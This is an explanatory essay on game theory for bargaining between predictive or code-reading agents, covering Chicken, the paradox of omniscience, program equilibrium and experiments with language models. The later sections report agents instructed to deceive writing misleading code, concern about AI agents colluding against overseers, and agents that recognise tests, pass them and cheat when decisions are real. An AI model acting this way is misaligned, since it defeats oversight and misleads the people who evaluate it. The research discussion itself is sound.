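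Now suppose the machine's utility is the square root of its share. Half the universe is then worth about 71% as much as all of it, so the machine would want better than a 71% chance of getting everything before it gave up a guaranteed half. Or suppose its utility is the logarithm of one plus the number of paperclips it makes, so that making none is worth zero. If the universe has room for 10^50 paperclips, half the universe is worth about 99.4% as much as all of it, and the machine would reject any gamble with less than about a 99.4% chance of getting everything.

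An agent with diminishing returns is more willing to settle, but it can also get worse terms. Suppose two machines are dividing the universe and will both get nothing if they fight. One has linear utility, and the other's utility is the square root of its share. Nash's solution gives two thirds to the linear machine and one third to the other, because the linear machine has a higher critical risk. If each has an offer of half and considers holding out for 60%, the linear machine would accept up to a 17% chance of getting nothing, while the other would accept only about 9%. Rasmusen likewise finds that the more risk-averse player gets a smaller share.

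Diminishing returns can also cause a war. In Schwarz and Sonin's model, some stream of payments can always keep the peace when both sides have linear utility, even if each payment makes the aggressor stronger. With diminishing returns, there may be no such stream. The aggressor demands more as it grows stronger, and each further payment hurts the victim more than the last, so the victim may prefer to fight early, while it still has a reasonable chance of winning.

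An agent can also have increasing returns. If W needs at least 30 units to survive and anything less is worthless to it, W gains nothing from any settlement S would accept, because S would rather fight than let W keep more than 25. W's best option is then its 10% chance of winning the war. Murphy, a reader of Alexander's story, imagined a still more difficult opponent, a machine that would best achieve its goals if it were destroyed along with a large part of the nearby galaxies. The threat of a ruinous war wouldn't deter that machine, since such a war would serve its goals.

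## How predicting an opponent can be a disadvantage

Suppose driver 1 in Chicken can foresee what driver 2 will do and always makes the best response, and driver 2 knows this. If driver 2 swerves, driver 1 will dare, which leaves driver 2 with 1. If driver 2 dares, driver 1 will swerve, because 1 is better than −9, and driver 2 gets 5. So driver 2 dares, and driver 1 ends up with the lower payoff despite being the only one who can predict the other's choice.

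Being able to predict driver 2 raises driver 1's expected payoff from 2.67 in the mixed equilibrium to about 4.33, as long as driver 2 doesn't know this. Once driver 2 finds out, driver 1 gets only 1.

Foresight puts driver 1 in the position of moving second. The same can happen in the territory example. If W knows that S will foresee W's final demand and agree to anything better than war, W can demand 24 units, as if it had committed first.

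Prediction doesn't always hurt the predictor. When one side's gain is the other's loss, as with the fugitive and the pursuer at the bridges, a pursuer who foresees the fugitive's choice can only benefit. S would also benefit from knowing exactly what war would cost W, because it could make better offers and W couldn't change its costs in response. But foreseeing W's demand can hurt S, because W can choose the demand knowing that S will foresee it.

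### Brams's paradox of omniscience

The political scientist Steven Brams studied this problem as a question about God. *Superior Beings* (Brams, 2007; first published in 1983) describes games between an ordinary person and a being with supernatural powers. In these games, omniscience means knowing the person's choice in advance. The paradox of omniscience is that this foreknowledge can hurt the superior being if the person knows the being has it.

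In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams uses only the players' rankings of the outcomes. He finds the paradox in Chicken and five others of the 78 structurally different games in which two players have two strategies each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In each of the six, the person gets their best outcome and the superior being, who predicts the person's choice, gets a worse one. This result requires both the being's foresight and the person's awareness of it. Neither player has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other does, that would have led to the same result anyway.

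In two further games, the person gets only their second-best outcome, and there is another outcome that both players would prefer. The problem of the victor's promise can take this form. Suppose W decides whether to disarm, S decides whether to attack, and each ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with S's rank listed first.

| | W disarms | W stays armed |
|---|---|---|
| **S holds back** | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
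| **S attacks** | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |

If S foresees W's choice and makes the best response, it will attack if W disarms and hold back if W stays armed. W therefore stays armed. Both would prefer W to disarm and S to hold back, but S's foresight makes disarming too dangerous. If S had to choose without knowing what W would do, and the ranks were treated as utilities, each side would choose between its two options with equal probability and expect 2.5, whereas S gets only 2 with foresight.

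### Letting the players move again

Brams resolves the paradox by changing the rules. The players' first choices only determine where play begins. Either player can then switch strategy, the other can respond, and they continue in turn until the player with the next move prefers to stay. Only the final position determines their payoffs, and the players look ahead before they move.

Suppose driver 1 foresees that driver 2 will dare, and so swerves. Under the new rules, driver 1 can then switch to daring, which puts them on a collision course. Driver 2 would get −9 if play stopped there, so driver 2 swerves and driver 1 gets 5. Driver 2 can prevent this by swerving first, which gives each driver 3. Neither driver then wants to switch to daring. If driver 1 did, for example, driver 2 would dare in reply, and driver 1 would have to swerve and end up with 1. A driver 2 who begins by daring can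 therefore end up with 1 or 3, depending on who moves first, but not with 5.

This works only if the drivers can stay on a collision course for a while without crashing. That is reasonable for a slow crisis in which governments can send ships and recall them, but not for two cars a second apart. The best-known candidate is the Cuban missile crisis, which Brams (2001) discusses in *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis*. Many analysts have treated it as nuclear Chicken, though Brams had argued in 1977 that a different game fitted it better. The textbook chapter *Theory of Moves* explains that the theory leaves out mixed strategies and expected values. The theory therefore gives the same answer whether a crash is worth −9 or −99, and it cannot represent a small chance that the drivers crash while manoeuvring. Brams also identified six games with a second paradox of omniscience, which further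 moves may not resolve.

Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, in which each player chooses once. The Chicken example supports this, because driver 1 can do no better than swerve if driver 2's first choice is final. Brams's extra moves help only by changing the game. Jordan adds that other divine properties can be liabilities in these games too. But omniscience can also be an advantage. When players each try to get the best outcome for the others, they can all end up worse off, and Jordan argues that an omniscient player couldn't fall into this trap.

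### Slepnev's number game

Vladimir Slepnev described a similar puzzle in 2011, with money instead of cars. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) retells it as a game between a human and a program that can fully simulate the human. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

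The human doesn't really understand how the program works but has heard that it predicts very well. The human reasons that if they write 9, the program will predict this and write 1. So the human writes 9, and the program writes 1. The human can't safely write 10, because the program would then get nothing whatever it wrote, and would have no reason to write 0.

Soares and Fallenstein find this result uncomfortable, because the program does worse than a player with far less predictive power. The human couldn't have simulated the program, but succeeded by knowing one general fact about it.

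The result depends on three premises. First, the program has to learn the human's number before it chooses its own, though its prediction doesn't have to be perfect. In Chicken, suppose driver 1 predicts correctly with probability a and always acts on the prediction. Driver 2 expects 5a − 9(1 − a), or 14a − 9, from daring and a + 3(1 − a), or 3 − 2a, from swerving. Daring is better if driver 1 is right more than 75% of the time. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post from 2015, the players divide $3, and the greedy choice is better if the predictor is right more than half the time. The threshold is lower there because a failed demand leaves a player with nothing, while in Chicken it causes a crash.

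The second premise is that the human knows about the prediction. A human who thought the program was only guessing might well write 5, and the program would then get 5 too. If the human wrongly believed that the program could predict their choice, the program would be harmed just as much, because the human acts on that belief.

The third premise is that the program makes the best response to whatever number it foresees. If the human expected the program to write 5 whatever number it foresaw, they would do best to write 5 as well.

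Some readers of the 2015 post objected that the human was predicting too, since the human correctly expected the program to write 1. The author replied that the human could infer this only because the program was a good predictor. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) considers players who predict each other perfectly. Each knows what the other would do in every possible case, and if one had decided differently, the other would have anticipated that instead. Such a game may have no equilibrium of the kind Fourny defines, but if it has one, it is unique and Pareto efficient.

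### Refusing greedy demands as a policy

One reply to the puzzle is that the program should choose a single policy for answering all numbers, as an updateless agent does, instead of deciding separately how to answer each one, and that this policy should refuse greedy demands. If the program always writes 5 and the human knows this, the human writes 5. In Chicken, driver 1 could adopt a policy of copying whatever driver 2 is about to do. Driver 2 would then get 3 by swerving and −9 by daring, so driver 2 would swerve. Driver 1 must be able to predict driver 2 to follow this policy, so foresight becomes an advantage if driver 2 knows the policy.

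Soares and Fallenstein use an example about blackmail to argue for choosing policies. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both the researcher and a wealthy trading program at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million. The researcher can predict the program perfectly from its source code, and will release the virus only if confident that the program will pay. A program that decides after the virus is out will pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the program's policy is to refuse, the researcher never releases the virus.

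But in that example the blackmailer predicts the program, whereas the human in Slepnev's game can't. If the human doesn't know that the program refuses greedy demands, they will still write 9, and both will get nothing. The program in Soares and Fallenstein's version already chooses by policy, yet it still writes 1 because it predicts that the human will write 9 and treats that as fixed.

Whether the program should give in depends on what the human would have written if it were the kind of program that refuses. The human might have found this out and written 5, or might have heard only that the program was a powerful predictor and still written 9. The comparison is hard to define because the program's code already determines what it does, so we have to ask what would follow if the same code produced a different result. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that no satisfactory theory of such questions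 existed.

Without such a theory, we can still calculate how many opponents would have to respond to the program's policy for refusal to be worthwhile. Suppose a share v of humans will write 9 whatever the program's policy is, and the rest will write 5 if the program always writes 5. The program then averages 5(1 − v) dollars. If it always gave way, everyone would write 9 and it would get $1. Refusing is therefore better as long as v is below 80%. In Chicken, the limit for always refusing was only about 17%. The program loses just $1 when refusal fails, whereas driver 1 loses 10 units.

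An agent may also fail to adopt the policy in time. In another version of the blackmail example, the researcher has already copied the program's original code, and the program can change itself before the researcher decides whether to blackmail it. If the program considers only what the change would cause, it won't change itself, because the researcher is studying the old copy. But the old copy reasons in the same way, so the researcher can predict that the program will leave itself unchanged and pay.

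Refusal also doesn't determine what the program should ask for. If it can adopt a policy of always writing 5, it can also adopt one of always writing 9, and a human who knew about the second policy would do best to write 1. Conditional commitments solve problems in which the agents agree on which efficient outcome to aim for, as *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out, but agents playing Chicken may not agree on one.

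### A rock on the accelerator

A policy of refusal works by influencing the other side, so it doesn't work against an opponent that can't respond. A reader of the 2015 post pointed out that a car with a rock on its accelerator can beat any intelligent driver at Chicken. Driver 1 should swerve if it is certain that nobody put the rock there on purpose, just as it should if the other driver has fainted.

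Another reader objected that a rock can't win because it has no preferences and nothing to lose. The first replied that the rock could equally be described as having a driver's preferences but being unable to act on them, since it would behave the same way. The dispute makes no difference to driver 1. A third reader observed that a driver who panics, reacts slowly or has bad judgement would do just as well as a rock. Such a driver does have preferences, and gets the 5.

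A driver might therefore want to become more like a rock, and Samin argued for refusing even unresponsive opponents in order to remove this incentive. A good simulator could try to be more selective. In the number game, the program could simulate the human again, this time telling the simulated human that the program always writes 5. If the simulated human then writes 5, the real one is responding to the program's reputation, and a policy of refusal might have worked. If the simulated human still writes 9, refusing gains nothing in this game, and the program can take its $1.

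But this rule rewards people for making themselves unresponsive before they play, or for avoiding news of the program's policy. To remove the reward, the program would have to take into account how the human became unresponsive. It could then deter someone from putting a rock on the accelerator and jumping out of the car, provided that they knew about its policy when they made the decision, but it couldn't prevent a rock from falling there by accident.

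### Choosing not to know

A predictor can also avoid the disadvantage by giving up its ability to predict. If driver 1 puts on a blindfold and driver 2 sees this, they play ordinary Chicken, and driver 1's expected payoff is 2.67 instead of 1. The blindfold doesn't help driver 1 unless driver 2 can see it.

Poulsen and Roos (2010), in *Do people make strategic commitments?*, tested whether people understand this. Their game was much like Slepnev's, with 100 points to divide. Player A made a demand, then player B did, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than 100. The game had four versions. In the first two, B decided whether to see A's demand before A made it, and A learned what B had decided only in the first. In the third, B decided after A had made the demand, and in the fourth, B always saw it. At the University of Copenhagen, 254 people each played one version for 15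 rounds, keeping the same role but changing partners at random.

If both players care only about money, A should demand 99 or 100 from a B who will see the demand. If A knows that B won't see it, the obvious aim is an even split. B should therefore refuse to look at the demand if A will know about the refusal, and should look at it if A won't.

When A knew what B had decided, fewer than 40% of B players avoided the information at first, but more than 85% did by the end, and the average over all rounds was about 71%. When A didn't know, only 18% avoided it on average, and when B decided after A's demand, 11% did. *Information Avoidance*, by Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, reviews evidence that people sometimes avoid useful, free information for nonstrategic reasons. But a general dislike of information wouldn't explain why B players avoided it so much more often when A knew their decision.

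The working paper, *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (2009), gives the average demands and earnings in points:

| | A's demand | B's demand | A earned | B earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knows that B won't look | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| A knows that B will look | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| B doesn't look, but A doesn't know | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| B looks, but A doesn't know | 59.9 | 43.6 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

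When B visibly refused to look, B gained about 15 points and A lost nothing, because disagreement was much less common. When B refused in secret, B lost about 12 points, because A still asked for about 60 while B usually asked for half.

The players learned to avoid the information mainly through experience. The share who avoided it grew by about 3.5 percentage points a round, and players were more likely to avoid it if they had earned more by doing so before. When looking was the better choice, most players looked from the start. Poulsen and Roos contrast their results with a market experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann, in which many people chose to move second even though moving first was always better, and were slow to stop. Poulsen and Roos suggest that the value of committing may be easier to learn in a simple bargaining game.

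Players who looked at their opponent's demand did better than the theory predicts, because they didn't always make the best response. In the version where B always saw A's demand, B asked for more than was left about 22% of the time after a demand of 65, and 70% of the time after a demand of 80. A demand of 65 therefore earned A about 51 points on average, and a demand of 80 only 24. B players gave up points when they refused, but their refusals made large demands less profitable. Players who looked still earned much less than those who visibly didn't.

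The laboratory's computer enforced B's decision and reported it truthfully to A. An agent that can simulate its rival would have to show that it hadn't, which is difficult when it could run the simulation privately on its own hardware. It would also have an incentive to cheat. If driver 2 believes that driver 1 is blindfolded, driver 1 can peek and get 4.33 instead of 2.67.

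## When it pays to be readable by a rival

In Chicken, driver 2 gains when driver 1 can predict driver 2's move, because driver 2 can then dare without having to convince anyone. Being predictable can also help an agent make credible promises. In the territory example, S gets 85 units if W trusts S and disarms in return for 15 units, but only 75 if W doubts S's word and fights. If W could read S's decision rule and see that S would keep the terms, S would need no hostage, guarantor or reputation.

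### A visible disposition to keep promises

People can often tell whom to trust, even though they can't read one another's decision rules. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier compared two kinds of people. Straightforward maximisers do whatever serves them best at each moment, even if that means breaking an agreement. Constrained maximisers keep their agreements with people they expect to do the same. Gauthier argued that constrained maximisers do better, because others will offer them deals that they wouldn't offer a likely cheat. His argument assumes that people can judge one another's character better than chance, though not necessarily perfectly.

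How accurately W must judge S's honesty depends on how much S can gain by cheating. Suppose W disarms for an honest S with probability h, and for a dishonest S posing as an honest one with probability d. If W doesn't disarm, they fight. An honest S expects 75 + 10h. A dishonest S takes everything once W has disarmed, so it expects about 75 + 25d. S therefore does better by being honest only if d is less than 40% of h. For example, if W disarms for an honest S 90% of the time, honesty is better for S only if a dishonest S would fool W less than 36% of the time.

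The economist Robert Frank made a similar argument about emotions in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Someone who would feel guilty about cheating may keep a promise even when nobody could catch them breaking it. If the feeling shows in their face or voice, it attracts partners, and over a lifetime those partnerships can be worth more than the gains from cheating.

But a cheat who could blush at the right moments would attract the same partners as an honest person, and would gain more by breaking the deals. Frank answered that signs like blushing are hard to produce at will. He accepted that some cheats would succeed anyway, partly because checking people takes effort. If nearly everyone is honest, few people bother to check, so cheats do well and become more common until checking is worthwhile again. He therefore expected honest and dishonest people to coexist.

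Rivals who can read an agent's code can see what will make its decision, provided that the agent will really run that code. When a person blushes, the blush is only evidence of how they will decide.

### Programs that cooperate with their copies

A program game makes this idea precise. Each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. The players are the people or organisations that submit the programs, so ordinary game theory applies to their choice of program.

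In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Preston McAfee described a way to reach cooperation in 1984, and Moshe Tennenholtz developed it in 2004 under the name "program equilibrium". Each player submits a program that compares the other program's text with its own. Each program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise.

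When both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who wanted to defect would have to submit different code, and the other program would detect the difference and defect as well. The defector would then get at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. The program doesn't have to predict anything, so two copies can't get stuck simulating each other.

Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this approach works only if both players submit exactly the same program. Renaming a variable is enough to turn cooperation into defection. They imagine two charities whose AI systems would both benefit from a joint plan but run different code, because each system is written around its own charity's causes. Two sides at war are even less likely to have the same code. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because a player facing a program that always defects can do no better than defect.

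### Cooperation without identical code

One repair is for each program to look for a proof that the other will cooperate. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches every proof up to a certain length, cooperates if it finds such a proof, and otherwise defects. As long as its logical system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it.

It isn't obvious what two copies of DupocBot will do. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other cooperates, which seems to require an endless chain of proofs. They do cooperate if the length limit is high enough, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

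1. If there were a short enough proof that both programs cooperate, both would find it.
2. They would then cooperate, so the statement would be true.
3. The logical system can itself prove that "if this statement has a short enough proof, it is true".
4. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system can prove this about a statement, it can prove the statement.
5. The proof therefore exists, both programs find it, and they cooperate.

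The opposite program, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, by the same argument with "defect" in place of "cooperate", even though its rule sounds friendlier than DupocBot's. How DupocBot and CupodBot would play against each other was an open problem until *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved it for a specific logical system. Exchanging the two actions everywhere turns each program into the other, so the programs must choose opposite actions. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, so it must be the one that defects, while CupodBot cooperates and is exploited.

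The other repair is simulation. Oesterheld's program cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result, so it can cooperate with programs whose code looks nothing like its own. Always defecting against it is worse than cooperating, because the defector gets 4 in that 1% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.03 instead of 3.

Neither repair makes an arbitrary opponent easy to read. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) recalls a 2013 tournament in which people submitted programs that could read one another's source code. Analysing the code worked so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played randomly.

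### What conditional commitments can achieve

Programs like these make conditional commitments. In 2010, Adam Kalai and his co-authors proved a commitment folk theorem for two players who can each make their action depend on the other's commitment. Some equilibrium produces any pair of payoffs that the players could achieve together, if necessary by following a shared random signal, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. The commitments are voluntary, since either player may decline to make one and play the original game.

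In the proof, each player commits to play its part if the other has made the matching commitment, and otherwise to hold the other to the lowest payoff it can. Repeated games have similar folk theorems, in which players punish cheating in later rounds. With conditional commitments, the threat of punishment works in a single meeting, which matters for a war that the two sides expect to fight only once.

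But the theorem allows many outcomes and doesn't determine which one occurs. In Chicken, each driver can secure a payoff of 1 by swerving, so the equilibrium outcomes include both drivers swerving and either driver daring while the other swerves. In the territory example, the theorem allows every settlement that leaves W with between 5 and 25 units. Readable programs can make any of these settlements reliable, but their owners still have to agree on one.

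### A conditional surrender as a program

Suppose W submits this program:

1. Read S's program.
2. If S's program will leave W 15 units after W disarms, disarm.
3. Otherwise, fight.

S submits a program that leaves W 15 units if W's program will disarm on those terms, and fights otherwise. Each program's action depends on the other's, so both peace and war would be consistent outcomes. The programs can resolve this by comparing their source code, searching for proofs about each other or simulating each other, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

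S has no better program to submit:

| What S's program does | What W's program does | S gets | W gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves W 15 units and keeps to it | Disarms | 85 | 15 |
| Offers W only 14 units | Fights | 75 | 5 |
| Offers 15, then attacks once W has disarmed | Fights | 75 | 5 |
| Attacks at once | Fights | 75 | 5 |

The third row shows the kind of cheating that W had to fear when it had only S's promise. Here, the instruction to attack is part of S's program, so W's program finds it and W never disarms. W can't gain by changing its program either. If it asked for 20 units, S's program would fight, and W would get 5 instead of 15.

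The programs also make W's threat credible, as long as nobody can switch W's program off. A human government might back down after S refused its terms, but W's program fights because that is its next instruction. W therefore doesn't need a vengeful general or a special theory of rationality to carry out the threat.

The same programs would work with 24 or 6 in place of 15. If W's program demands 24 and S's program won't leave more than 6, they fight, even though each can read the other perfectly. S's program can respond to W's program, but the people who wrote it had to decide in advance which terms it would accept. Programs that could renegotiate before fighting might avoid some of these wars.

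### Paying to simulate an opponent

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and respond to its actual move. They proved that this option creates new equilibria in which both players do better if distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, but that it leaves both worse off in some other games.

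The territory example shows how the option can help. Suppose W can give up 1 unit to simulate S before deciding whether to disarm. If S were sure to keep its word, W wouldn't check, and S could then gain by cheating. So in the new equilibrium, S keeps its word only 80% of the time. W simulates S 60% of the time and otherwise disarms without checking. S averages 85 units and W averages 12, compared with 75 and 5 from war.

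S keeps its word more often when simulating it takes less from W's payoff. If simulation takes only 0.1 units, S keeps its word 98% of the time and W averages 14.7, while S still gets 85. If it takes more than about 3.3 units, W would rather fight. There is also still an equilibrium in which W fights without simulating S, because it assumes that S would cheat.

This is much like Frank's mixture of honest people and cheats, where some cheating survives because nobody would take the trouble to check an opponent who was always honest.

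Simulation can hurt both sides. Suppose W can send a trading convoy by a northern or a southern road. If S leaves the convoy alone, both sides gain 3. If S ambushes the road the convoy takes, S gains 5 and W loses 5. If S ambushes the other road, S loses 5 and W still gains 3. If W sends no convoy, S loses 1 by setting an ambush. When S can't predict W, W chooses a road at random. An ambush would then gain S nothing on average, so S leaves the convoy alone and both sides gain 3.

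Now suppose S can give up 0.1 of its payoff to run a simulator that reveals which road W is about to use. Robbing a convoy it has located is worth more to S than trade, so W can't keep sending convoys. In equilibrium, W sends one only 5% of the time. W gains nothing on average and S gains only 0.15. S would be better off without the simulator if W knew it had none. W could also protect itself by using a source of randomness that S couldn't reproduce to choose the road.

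In the first example, simulation tells W whether S can be trusted. In the second, it tells S where W is vulnerable.

### Revealing a secret only to a side that won't exploit it

A single inspection may reveal both a side's strength and its vulnerabilities. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe two countries close to war over territory. Country 1 makes an offer without knowing whether country 2's army is weak or strong. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer, and a strong country 2 rejects it and fights.

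A strong country 2 would like to prove its strength by inviting inspectors. Economists have found that such disclosure often spreads by itself. Once the strongest reveal what they have, silence looks like weakness, so the next strongest reveal theirs too. But here, country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who assessed its army would find out which. Country 1 doesn't guess where to attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one, but it would attack if it knew the location. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and war can follow even though country 2 could have proved its strength.

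DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making the disclosure conditional. Country 2's program reveals its information only to a program already committed to using it in an agreed way. If the other program lacks that commitment, country 2 discloses nothing and plays a punishment strategy. They extend the commitment folk theorem to this setting and show that players can reach any efficient outcome in which each expects at least what it could secure for itself.

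In the territory example, an S that was 80% sure that war would cost W 5 units instead of nothing did best by offering 5 and risking war. Suppose a W with no war costs can prove it has none, but only by exposing a weak point. Its program could show the proof only to a program that will then leave it 12 units and not attack the weak point. S gets 88 units from that agreement instead of 75 from war. If S still offers 5 to any W that reveals nothing, it averages 93.6 units, compared with 91 from offering 5 to every W.

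Conditional disclosure removes one of the standard causes of war, private information that a side has a reason to hide. It requires both sides to be able to make binding commitments already, so it can't explain how they acquired that ability. It also leaves open which efficient settlement they should choose.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that can do this without requiring an identical opponent. Like Oesterheld's program, it sometimes cooperates unconditionally so that the chain of simulations ends. An opponent can exploit this by cheating, but if the chance of unconditional cooperation is 1%, it can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

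### Language models that read each other's programs

Language models can now do some of the reading that the programs in 2013 failed at. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave models the source code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and the strategies' names, and 84.2% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models were less accurate on strategies that made random choices.

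Newer models have overtaken all of those in the test. But the test question was easier than the one W faces, because it concerned a single, very simple opponent. W has to know how S's program will respond to W's own program, which is itself a response to S's.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After each match, each agent saw the other's code and the results, then wrote a new program. Each run repeated this ten times, and each pairing had ten runs. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting their opponents, and a third group to deceive opponents where that would help.

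Only the deceptive agents often wrote code meant to mislead a reader, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the deceptive and payoff-maximising agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which the more successful kinds of agent spread. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over. In a grid game where agents collect coins, the payoff-maximising agents always took over.

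The programs examined their opponents' code much less after the first match. The agents still adapted to one another, but increasingly between matches or by having their programs react to the opponent's moves. So these results are only partly about programs that read each other. In a single war, neither side would have earlier matches to learn from.

Glass used strategies written in plain English instead of code. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum equally with the other or takes it all, and the dictator's strategy can depend on the text of the other player's strategy. A language model reads both texts and decides what the dictator does. Each of nine strategies played dictator against all nine, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 made the original decisions. Two other models judged the same pairs, and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 97.5% of the original decisions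 and Claude Fable 5 with 96.3%.

Always sharing and always taking both did badly. For six of the nine strategies, including these two, some other strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. The remaining three were all conditional. One treats its opponents as they would treat it. Another shares with cooperators but takes from anyone who gives to exploiters. The last treats its opponents as they would treat someone who always shares.

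The last two of these strategies take from each other. Both reward cooperation and punish exploitation, but they differ in how they treat someone who gives to everyone, and each counts the other's treatment as an offence. Perfect readability causes this conflict, because it exposes the rule that each strategy punishes in the other.

The first strategy is ambiguous when both players use it. If each shares only with someone who would share with them, both sharing and both taking are consistent with what they wrote. The model chose sharing, reasoning that the strategy was cooperative in spirit. Löb's theorem implies that two copies of DupocBot will cooperate, but here sharing depended on a charitable reading, which a rival in a war might not give.

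Strategies in Glass also couldn't be misrepresented, because the model carried out the same text it read. The models judged between other players' strategies and had nothing of their own at stake.

### How much a rival needs to see

Real agents will often know only part of how an opponent works. Duclaux and colleagues studied this with eight simple programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program receives a signal about which of the eight it is facing and cooperates if it is confident enough that the opponent is among those it would cooperate with. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes.

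Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50% confidence needed a transparency of 0.14, or 0.07 if the signal was based on the code's text instead of its behaviour. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

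The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on unsettled assumptions about proofs. They suggest that two sides may not need to read each other perfectly to cooperate, but that a small loss of transparency can sometimes end cooperation altogether. Duclaux and colleagues regard this cooperation as a danger because they worry about AI agents colluding against their overseers.

Which parts of its code an agent reveals matters as well as how much it reveals. Duclaux and colleagues also proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, readability adds no new outcomes to equilibria without randomisation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. Suppose S shows W thousands of pages of genuine code, but keeps the few lines that decide whether to attack a disarmed opponent in a file W can't see. S can change those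 lines without W noticing, so W should trust S no more than it did before seeing the code.

### The costs of being readable

An agent that its rival can read can lose by revealing the worst terms it would accept, unless its program visibly refuses low offers and the rival takes that into account. When one side's gain is the other's loss, as with the fugitive at the bridges, being readable never helps the agent and may hurt it.

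An agent can also lose because a rival misreads it. In Glass's game, a player gains about five times as much when another player shares with it as it loses by sharing. A cooperative player whose strategy is mistaken for an exploitative one therefore loses far more than it would by sharing once when it didn't need to. So players do better with a strategy that is easy to understand, even if a more complicated one would handle some cases better.

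Sharing code can expose secrets before the two sides have agreed on anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating an agent's private information from the code for its strategy, and sharing only that code. Alternatively, each agent could put a copy of itself into a secure box, provided both sides trusted the box. The copies would inspect each other and report only what their commitments allowed. If either tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

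Faking is the imitation objection again. S could show W an honest program but run a different one, and W would have to inspect S's hardware to rule this out. A program might also behave well only when it can tell that someone is simulating it. DiGiovanni and Clifton's design guards against this by hiding from each program how deep in the chain of simulations it is, so it can't tell a simulation from the real decision. Ordinary tests are weaker protection, because an agent that can recognise them can pass every one and still cheat when the decision is real. Duclaux and colleagues note that people have the same concern about AI systems that can tell when someone is evaluating them.

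Trained neural networks are harder still to verify, even for a rival with complete access. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that a network's decision rule is spread across millions of numbers with no clear individual meaning, and that very different sets of numbers can produce the same behaviour. W might therefore learn very little about whether S would keep its promise from seeing all of S's numbers. Lin and colleagues propose that agents write their strategies as ordinary code and use language models to interpret them. This makes the strategy readable, but W still has to know that S's network won't override the code.

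Theorists have begun to extend program games to agents of this kind. In *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026), players choose sets of numbers instead of programs, and each player's behaviour can depend on the other's numbers. This connects the theory to how networks learn, but doesn't make a large network's promises easier to check.

Agents can sometimes cooperate without reading each other. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each agent proposes an action and then decides whether to commit to the combined plan. If all of them commit, the system makes them carry it out. Otherwise they choose freely. No agent has to reveal its code or its strategy for other situations. In experiments, agents that learned under this system cooperated more than agents trained by several standard methods. But the computer running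 the experiment enforced the plans, and S and W would need something that could still enforce theirs after W had disarmed.

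## What happens when both sides try to commit first

In the territory example, whichever side binds itself first can get nearly all of the 20 units that peace saves, so both have a reason to try. If both bind themselves to greedy demands, they fight, and each gets less than it would have got by giving way. Economists have found that even bargainers who understand this danger may accept it, because a side that manages to commit alone gains so much.

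### Demands that a side may be unable to drop

Schelling described bargaining as a struggle to commit, but mostly through examples. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, built the first formal model of this struggle. In his model, both sides announce demands simultaneously, before they know how hard it will be to back down. For example, a government that promises never to give up a province may learn only later how badly voters would punish a retreat.

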